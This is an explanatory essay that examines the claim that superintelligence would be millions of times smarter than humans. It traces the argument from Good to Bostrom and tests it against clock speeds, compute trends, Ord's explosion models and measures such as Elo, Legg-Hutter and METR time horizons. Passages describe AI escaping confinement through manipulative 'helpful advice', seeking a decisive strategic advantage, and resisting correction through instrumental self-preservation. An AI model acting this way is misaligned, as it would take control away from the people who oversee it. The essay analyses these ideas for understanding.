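# Superintelligence as a million-fold gap in cognitive power, and the argument that it leads to utopia or catastrophe

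## What is the argument, and who has made it?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since the 1950s, a few mathematicians, philosophers and popular writers have tried to work out what would happen if someone built one. Several concluded that it would be so much more intelligent than humans that the result would be either wonderful or disastrous, with little chance of anything in between.

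Proponents usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. A program that can only play chess is not an AGI, even if it beats every grandmaster. The usual route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe how machines that made themselves smarter would then find and make further improvements, quickly leaving human intelligence far behind. Such very rapid growth is called an intelligence explosion.

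Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers, or humanity, want. It is separate from capability, since a system could be very good at reaching a goal that nobody would have chosen for it.

With those terms in hand, the argument has four steps:

1. Machines can exceed human minds by a very large factor, often put at thousands or millions.
2. The range of ability among humans is narrow, so AI will not stop near it, and we cannot foresee what lies beyond.
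3. A mind that far above ours could transform the world, for us or against us.
4. The outcome will therefore be extreme, one way or the other.

Step 1 is about the size of the cognitive gap between minds. The gap may be in the speed of thinking, the number of copies at work or the quality of thought, and writers who describe a million-fold advantage do not always mean the same kind. Step 2 makes two claims. The first is that if the distance from a dull person to a genius is short on the full scale of possible minds, an AI climbing that scale will pass through the human range quickly. The second is that once it has, people trying to guess its thoughts would be like a chimpanzee trying to guess ours.

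Step 3 infers power over the world from cognitive ability. Step 4, the claim that there are only two outcomes, depends on alignment, and a reader can accept the first three steps without accepting it. Proponents argue that a machine able to remake the world will do so according to whatever aims it has. They expect it to end disease and poverty if its aims match ours, and they expect that nobody could stop it or correct it afterwards if its aims differ. They think a middling outcome is unlikely because it would require a machine with enormous power over human affairs to leave them more or less as they were.

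### Good and the intelligence explosion

The idea that machines would overtake us is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machine thinking, once begun, would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. For the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion, the timeline cites I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team.

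Good gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns neurons and the early artificial networks that imitated them. Near the end, Good predicted that once engineers have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" follows, machines take over the problems of science and technology, and people no longer need to work. Good thought that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The lecture therefore contains steps 3 and 4 of the argument, as well as what researchers now call the alignment problem.

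He also expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it came near a critical size, and if so, the world would go from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones in a very short time. He therefore valued the slower work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

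Later writers mostly quote a different paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than we can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

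The same paper has an early version of the claim that AI will not stop near the human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human ability would be a poor investment, but he answered that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no detailed cost estimate and relied on his sense that the hard part is reaching ordinary human ability.

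Good even tried to put a price on the thing. He took an existing estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. Then he added that the sign was uncertain. The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and there was also the opposite possibility, that the human race would become redundant. His own inclination was hopeful, or at any rate urgent. The paper's first sentence makes the survival of man depend on building such a machine early, and its conclusions put the chance of one within the twentieth century at better than even. (When he wrote of a million-fold advantage over the brain, he meant the pulse rate of computer components, not the speed of thought.)

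### Vinge and the wall across the future

Good called the coming change "unimaginable" but did not develop the idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made unforeseeability a central part of the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

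Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching some "essential singularity". Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence central to the idea. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the lower animals. A science-fiction writer himself, he also reported that writers in the genre who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the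 future".

He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and Vinge thought that even this would be impossible to keep locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better mind as well as a faster one. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like. To illustrate, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thought, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. He noted that most speculation assumed the weak kind, but believed that thinking about the strong kind would produce the best guesses about the future.

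Vinge admired Good's account of the runaway but thought that Good had stopped short of its most disturbing consequences. Vinge said that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He described human extinction, which he suggested might not be the most frightening possibility, but also a golden age of continuing progress and near-immortality. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. His work therefore supports the first three steps of the argument, but it is doubtful whether it supports the fourth.

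### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Urban

The best-known version of the claim in step 2, that human intelligence spans a narrow range, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) redrew the everyday scale of intelligence to put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with a long empty stretch beyond them. He placed them close together because their brains have the same design, with the same parts.

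Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its fullest academic treatment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted superintelligence into three forms: speed (the same thinking done faster), collective (many minds working together) and quality (better thinking). Earlier writers had mostly asserted that a superior mind would prevail (step 3), and Bostrom's main contribution was to explain how it might. He argued that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. It would have reason to seek one under almost any goal, because resources and self-preservation help with nearly everything. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. The book brought the argument to readers well beyond specialists. The *New Yorker* profiled Bostrom the following year in *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian,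 2015), with a subheading about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

Many readers first met the argument in a long, very informal essay by Tim Urban (2015) on his blog Wait But Why, which covers all four steps. Urban begins with a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, then says that quality of thought matters far more than speed. He uses a staircase of minds to argue that we could never comprehend a machine even two steps above us, and concludes from this that there is "no way to know what ASI will do" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For step 3 he draws on Bostrom, who found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to overcome ageing and death.

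Urban illustrates step 4 as humanity on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and permanent survival on the other. He credits Bostrom with the idea that each side is an "attractor state", a condition that a species may fall into and does not leave. On this view, superintelligence is likely to knock us off the beam in one direction or the other, though Urban allows at one point that the result might be "something in between". Little in the essay is new, but it joined the steps so that a reader who accepts the staircase has already accepted most of the argument for the beam.

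### How high is the bar?

These writers do not all use the same threshold for superintelligence. Good compared it with the cleverest individual. Bostrom's 2014 definition is similar but broader, covering any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. It excludes a chess program, however strong, and does not specify how anyone would build the system, whether it would be conscious, or how many humans it must outperform at once.

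Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a much more demanding test in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They place AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserve "ASI" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, it would have to surpass the result of 300,000 years of skilled labour in about a year.

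The experts in this comparison can use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable, and a large enough group with unlimited means could always match an ASI by building one and giving it the problem. The DeepMind researchers also considered defining ASI as a system that performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They decided against that definition, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

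An AI somewhat better than the best human specialist in every field would come close to meeting Good's definition, and might meet Bostrom's, depending on how strictly one reads "greatly". It would not meet the DeepMind standard if a whole research field could still outdo it. But it may be closer to that standard than it seems, because software can be copied. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so much of the remaining improvement could come from running and coordinating many copies, without any one of them becoming much smarter.

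The argument is relevant in late 2026 because many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI, its usual starting point, within the coming decade, and because AI has begun to automate parts of AI research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it) grows about tenfold a year. They report that current systems can, at high cost, generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

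## Where does the figure of millions come from, and could it be reached?

The figure usually comes from comparing brain cells with computer chips. Bostrom's 2014 book puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the clock rate of a modern microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, which makes the processor ten million times faster. Nerve fibres also carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while processors can communicate by light, which is about 2.5 million times as fast.

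Other writers assumed a round figure of a million and worked out what it would mean for a mind. A year lasts about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky (2006) used this example in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, brought the figure to a much larger audience in a talk that Davey (2016) summarised in *Sam Harris TED Talk*. Harris asked listeners to imagine a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at MIT. He said that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in one week.

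The multiplication is correct, since a million weeks is about 19,200 years. Harris added that being six months ahead of the competition would mean being 500,000 years ahead. That also follows from a million-fold speedup, but only if the competitors keep thinking at human speed for the whole six months.

Both examples describe what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might partly cope by being very small or living in a virtual world. Whether anyone could build a mind a million times faster than a person's depends on whether thoughts speed up as much as circuits do.

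### Clock speed and thinking speed

A processor's clock is a regular electrical pulse that times its smallest steps. A thought would take many ticks of this clock, so comparing the speed of machine and human thought requires an estimate of how many. The essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* assumes a thousand or fewer, for a machine whose circuits copy the architecture of the brain. At a billion ticks a second, such a machine would have at least a million thoughts a second, which is at least a million times as fast as a person if a person has about one thought a second. Today's AI systems do not run on such circuits.

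Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a more modest claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and fast neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They assumed that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing. A billion divided by a thousand, then by a hundred, is 10,000, so they concluded that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, which is a hundredth of Harris's figure. They repeat the claim on the book's website, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, and add that they did not intend the thousand as a prediction of how many operations a neuron really takes.

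Some critics think a thousand clock ticks is far too few to match one neuron firing. A neuron has around a thousand incoming connections, so a single firing might correspond to a thousand multiplications, each needing a great many transistors. But operations done in parallel take no extra time. Only steps that must happen in order limit the speed, and since one multiplication takes roughly eight ticks, a thousand ticks leave room for a fairly long chain of them. This reply seems good if the machine is designed to be as fast as possible, but it doesn't show how fast existing machines think.

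Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked that out for large language models, the programs behind most current AI assistants. These generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Each token requires a long series of matrix multiplications. Erdil used the A100, an Nvidia chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With all such delays included, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

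A typical large model has around 100 layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before and needs at least two multiplications, one after the other. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds. The model can therefore produce about 50 tokens a second, and each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. At the rate Bostrom gives, a neuron could fire four times in those 20 milliseconds.

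Fifty tokens is perhaps 20 words, according to a rough estimate in the discussion below the essay. A fast typist writes about one word a second, so the model writes about 20 times as fast. People speak at around 150 words a minute and read silently at around 240, so the model is about eight times as fast as speech and five times as fast as reading. These figures are for early 2024 hardware. Engineers can make a model faster by giving it fewer layers, which lowers its quality, or by designing chips with shorter delays. But even a hundredfold improvement on Erdil's estimate would only raise the ratios to between 500 and 2,000.

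The ratio is much larger for some other tasks. When a model reads a text, all the words are available at once, so the chip can process many in parallel. Genewein and colleagues report that current models can take in several books in seconds. If that means three books of 100,000 words in ten seconds, the model reads about 7,500 times as fast as a person. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as we do. A single figure for how much faster machines think would have to average over all these tasks, and there is no obvious way to weight them.

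A machine may first reach human level at a task slowly and at great expense, and become fast and cheap later. Around 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play chess at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Chess programs on ordinary computers could match the top players only if they had orders of magnitude more computing time. This history is a counterexample to an argument made by one of Erdil's readers, that whenever a machine can do a task at all, it does it much faster than we can.

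In the same discussion, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models argued that a machine that thinks a million times faster is physically possible with 2024 manufacturing. Current chips reuse a limited number of multiplying circuits. The engineer proposed giving every weight (an adjustable number that a neural network learns) its own multiplying circuit. If the chip ran at the clock rate of Nvidia's H100, and the brain takes one or two thousand steps a second, each layer would run about a million times faster than its biological equivalent. A model with 175 billion weights built this way would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

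Another participant objected that a single chip with around 10^15 multipliers, which may be the number of connections in the brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross a kilometre of it only 300,000 times a second, and a clock held to that rate would be about 300 times faster than the brain. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over some 10,000 smaller chips joined by optical links, but the objector replied that the delay between chips would still slow each token. They did not settle the matter, but the engineer agreed that companies have little reason to build such a machine, because the same silicon earns more money when many slower systems share it. He also thought that the physical world would limit research at far lower speeds.

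A million-fold speed advantage is a speculative design target. The best reason to expect some large advantage is that the brain has to run on about 20 watts, and evolution seems to have met this limit by making the brain slow and very parallel. Engineers can use far more power, so if they find software that matches human thinking at any speed, they will probably be able to make it faster.

### More copies

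Erdil thought it more sensible to compare the total computation that machines and people do. He used an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which is about what one 700-watt H100 GPU can do. Eight billion people would then do 8 × 10^24 operations a second, and matching them would take about eight billion H100s. Erdil would accept that AI cognition had become faster than ours in an important sense if all the world's AI systems together exceeded this total by orders of magnitude.

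That would be an advantage in the amount of thinking, which is also what the largest numbers in recent work measure. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends to estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Algorithms have also improved, so each year it takes about a third as much computation to reach a fixed level of performance as it did the year before. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to ten.

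If this continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. For every AI instance people can run now, they could then run more instances than there are human beings. Small errors compound over a decade, though, and without the rounding the factor would be 32 billion.

The trend in spending looks the least likely to last, since ten more years of it would mean spending nearly 10,000 times as much on hardware as today. Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate the gain without it. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, or about a million-fold in ten years. Work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. This million-fold figure has a clear unit, dollars for the same work. Prices have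 recently fallen even faster, but Genewein and colleagues attribute part of the drop to competition between sellers.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a higher growth rate, of more than 30-fold a year. They multiply a 4.5-fold annual increase in the computation used to train leading models by a threefold gain from better algorithms and another threefold gain from improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. The last factor comes from an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. This figure compares growth rates, not the abilities of individual minds. If human effort grows by 5% a year, AI effort growing 500 times as fast becomes 26 times as large in a year.

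Running more copies of a system adds workers, but Genewein and colleagues say it does not make an individual model more intelligent. If a theorem is beyond one model, a million copies may well fail in the same way, although some might succeed by luck or by trying different approaches. Copies help most with work that can be divided and done in parallel, as Bostrom said of collective superintelligence, the second form of superintelligence he described. He thought a collective could improve by adding members or organising them better.

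AI collectives would have some advantages over human ones. A copy of a model starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a new employee needs training. Copies could also pool what they learn. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an AI running a company could talk fairly literally to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of management.

Developers can also spend effective compute on training a better model, which raises the ability of each copy, though it is much less clear by how much. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. With improvements after training, they put the factor closer to ten million. Over that period, the models went from producing barely coherent text to giving fluent answers, with more general knowledge than any living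 person has. So one input to intelligence has already increased a million-fold. Most people would call the improvement enormous, but I doubt many would call GPT-4 a million times as intelligent as GPT-2.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how capability will respond to further growth in compute. If each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute will produce only steady progress. If capability is proportional to compute, it will grow exponentially too. More advanced models may also need much more compute to run, in which case the number of copies would grow more slowly than in these estimates.

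### AI that improves AI

The estimates so far extend past trends, in which people did nearly all the research. If AI took over that research, the growth rate itself might rise. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that is common in recent models of this process:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly current capability drives further improvement.

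| Value of r | How capability grows |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | More and more slowly |
| 0 | By the same amount each year |
| Between 0 and 1 | Faster than a straight line, but slower than an exponential |
| 1 | Exponentially, by the same percentage each year |
| Above 1 | Hyperbolically, heading for infinity at a finite date |

Suppose r is 2, capability starts at 1, and k is set so that capability initially grows at a rate of 1 a year. Capability then reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve goes to infinity at the end of the year. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that the curve might describe events well for a while, and capability could rise a long way in that time.

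Whether r exceeds 1 depends on two effects that economists have studied in human research. The first is that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The second is that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In the version Ord discusses, A measures how efficiently AI researchers use a fixed stock of hardware, so doubling A doubles the AI workforce. The exponent is then 1 + λ − β, where λ is the return on extra researchers (at most 1) and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β. Ord notes that even then the model describes a "labour explosion", with more and more AI work of the same quality. The model may understate what would happen, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

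Ord's main criticism is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when it comes in rounds. An AI helps to design a successor, people or machines train and test it, and only then can the successor begin on the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot reach infinity by any date, however fast the improvements grow. With r equal to 2 and rounds of fixed length, growth is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but has no singularity.

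Growth can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. If the rounds instead lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. The size of each improvement matters little, because adding the same fixed amount in each round is sufficient if the rounds shorten fast enough.

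Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, and developing a better method for the main stage of training, months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a fast exponential rate once generation times could get no shorter, and finally level off. Kurzweil also considered an infinite singularity unlikely.

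A million-fold gain takes only 20 doublings, however, so it does not need a singularity. If capability doubled every three months, it would take five years. Ord's result therefore makes the infinite versions of the intelligence explosion less plausible but does not rule out very large finite gains. For those, the more important question is where the process would level off. It might stop at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of training data in some fields. It might also stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

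There is evidence that AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Ord's examples include AI finding better methods for training neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. He describes these as minor cases of partial automation. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is also already improving its successors by producing better training data.

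These examples do not show how much faster AI research is going as a whole. If writing code takes up a third of a research cycle and AI makes it instantaneous, the cycle is a third shorter and research goes only 1.5 times as fast. Faster growth would not prove that a singularity was coming either. Ord considers a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. On the standard equation this looks like hyperbolic growth, but a curve with the same pattern can rise forever without reaching infinity. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative about whether a singularity is coming.

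### "Times smarter"

Public predictions often leave out the unit. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said in 2024 that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans within about ten years. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and add millions of times the computing power of their own brains. His number is larger but easier to interpret, because engineers can measure computing power.

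Son's figure of 10,000 could mean several things. If he meant speed, it matches the estimate by Yudkowsky and Soares and is far above what Erdil calculated for language models. If he meant the number of AI workers, four years of growth at DeepMind's tenfold rate would produce that increase. If he meant training compute, the figure would be unremarkable, since the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was at least ten times larger. But "smarter" most naturally suggests Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. None of the calculations above gives a multiple for quality, and it is not clear that quality can be measured in units that would allow one.

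## Can intelligence be measured in multiples?

Calling one mind a million times as intelligent as another makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a zero that means none of the quantity. Length, weight and money all have ratio scales. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as the finishing order of a race shows who beat whom but not by how much. The Celsius scale has equal steps, but its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so the ratio changes with the units.

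IQ scores do not measure intelligence in multiples. Test designers give their questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert each rank into a number so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people of the same age, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average. The designers could have set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spread. Scores of 70 and 140 would then become 970 and 1,040, with no loss of information, and the higher score would no longer be double the lower one. Very high scores also lose their meaning because they depend on rank. About one person in 30,000 scores 160 or more, and fewer than one in ten billion would score 200, which is too rare to establish among the people now alive.

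Ord distinguishes two difficulties that any better measure would face. The first is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, thinks it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needed less data to reach the same performance would be more intelligent. The second, which gets less attention, is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking alone would not determine what number to give each system.

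### A million-fold gap at the chessboard

Chess shows how much depends on the choice of numbers, because hardly anyone disputes who the better players are. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If one player is ahead by d points, the odds in that player's favour are:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. Odds of a million to one correspond to a lead of 400 × log10(1,000,000) = 2,400 points. Recent world champions have had ratings of around 2,800, and someone who has just learned the rules might be at about 400, so on this measure a million-fold gap already exists between two human beings.

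The million-to-one odds of a champion beating a beginner come from a chain of players, not from direct observation. Each player beats the next at 10 to 1, and six such steps make a million. The odds also depend on what counts as one contest. Someone who wins 60% of single games against a slightly weaker opponent has odds of 1.5 to 1. With no change in either player's ability, the same person would win a match of 101 games, with no draws, about 98% of the time, which is nearly 50 to 1.

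The example is a problem for the view that a million-fold gap must put the greater mind beyond our understanding. A champion has an ordinary human brain, a great deal of talent and years of practice, and can often explain to a beginner why a move was good. But the example also gives the proponents some support, because it shows that a gap can decide a contest even when the weaker side can understand the stronger side's moves. The beginner has no realistic chance of winning, and understanding the moves afterwards does not change that.

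As Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic number, a player's strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year. Its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. Ord says that papers have contrasted chess with other fields because its progress is "only" linear, when they could equally have called it exponential. Progress may even speed up on one reasonable scale and slow down on another.

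Some claims hold on both scales. If a program's strength grew without limit, so would the logarithm of its strength, which is why Ord can discuss whether an intelligence explosion would reach infinity without first choosing a scale. But a claim about a million-fold lead depends on the scale. Dividing the two strengths gives a million, while dividing the Elo ratings, 2,800 and 400, gives seven, and the gap between those ratings is 2,400 points. So anyone who says that a superintelligence will be a million times smarter needs to say which scale they mean and why it is the right one.

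### A universal score with a ceiling

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale for all minds is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence, informally, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. It takes actions, receives observations and earns rewards, much like a player in a game. Their formula is:

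Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π (pi) is the agent, which mathematically is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
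- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

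No agent can score above 1, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Legg and Hutter identify the agent with the highest possible score as AIXI, a theoretical design that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment it might be in and plans for all of them, giving more weight to the simpler ones. If humans scored 0.1, even AIXI could be at most ten times as intelligent as we are. A million-fold lead is possible only if humans score at most a millionth of the maximum.

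We do not know what humans score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say how well we would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our own senses. They also wonder whether some learning programs might compare well with us. But a human score below a millionth looks unlikely, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. If one of these can be described in 19 bits or fewer, every agent scores at least 1/524,288, and no agent can score a million times higher than another. Whether such a short description exists depends on the programming language used to count the bits, which the definition does not specify.

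Individual games also limit how well any player can do. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time, while guessing at random is right a third of the time. The greatest possible mind would therefore do only 1.5 times as well as a random guesser.

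A superintelligence could still be far ahead of us in practice. The formula gives tiny weights to complicated environments, and running a company or curing a disease is very complicated, so an AI could be enormously better than humans at all such work and gain almost nothing in score. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score as a theoretical guide and not literally. They acknowledge the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, and suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of human interest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Every ratio between scores depends on those weights.

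The score is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. Genewein and colleagues say that programs can approach AIXI's performance from below as they get more computing power, but that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in score. Even a million-fold increase in computing power might therefore raise the score only modestly.

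### The length of task an AI can do

One widely used measure of AI has a true zero and a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then has the models attempt the same tasks. Each model makes around eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

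The hours in the result measure how long the tasks take people. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish in minutes, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, also gives 80% horizons for users who need more reliable results.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes. It later tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours. That is an increase of at least about 270-fold, or roughly eight doublings. Time has a true zero, so this ratio is meaningful, unlike a ratio of IQs. But it is a ratio of task lengths, and a model that can do tasks 270 times as long is not obviously 270 times as intelligent.

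Suppose a task is a chain of one-minute steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning that it succeeds at tasks of that length half the time, must get each step right about 82% of the time, since 0.82 raised to the power 3.5 is about a half. A model with a 16-hour horizon must get each step right about 99.93% of the time. The success rate per step has risen by a factor of only 1.2, while the failure rate has fallen about 250-fold. In real tasks, people and models can notice and correct mistakes, but all these numbers would still describe the same improvement, and it would be hard to argue that one of them is the true increase in intelligence.

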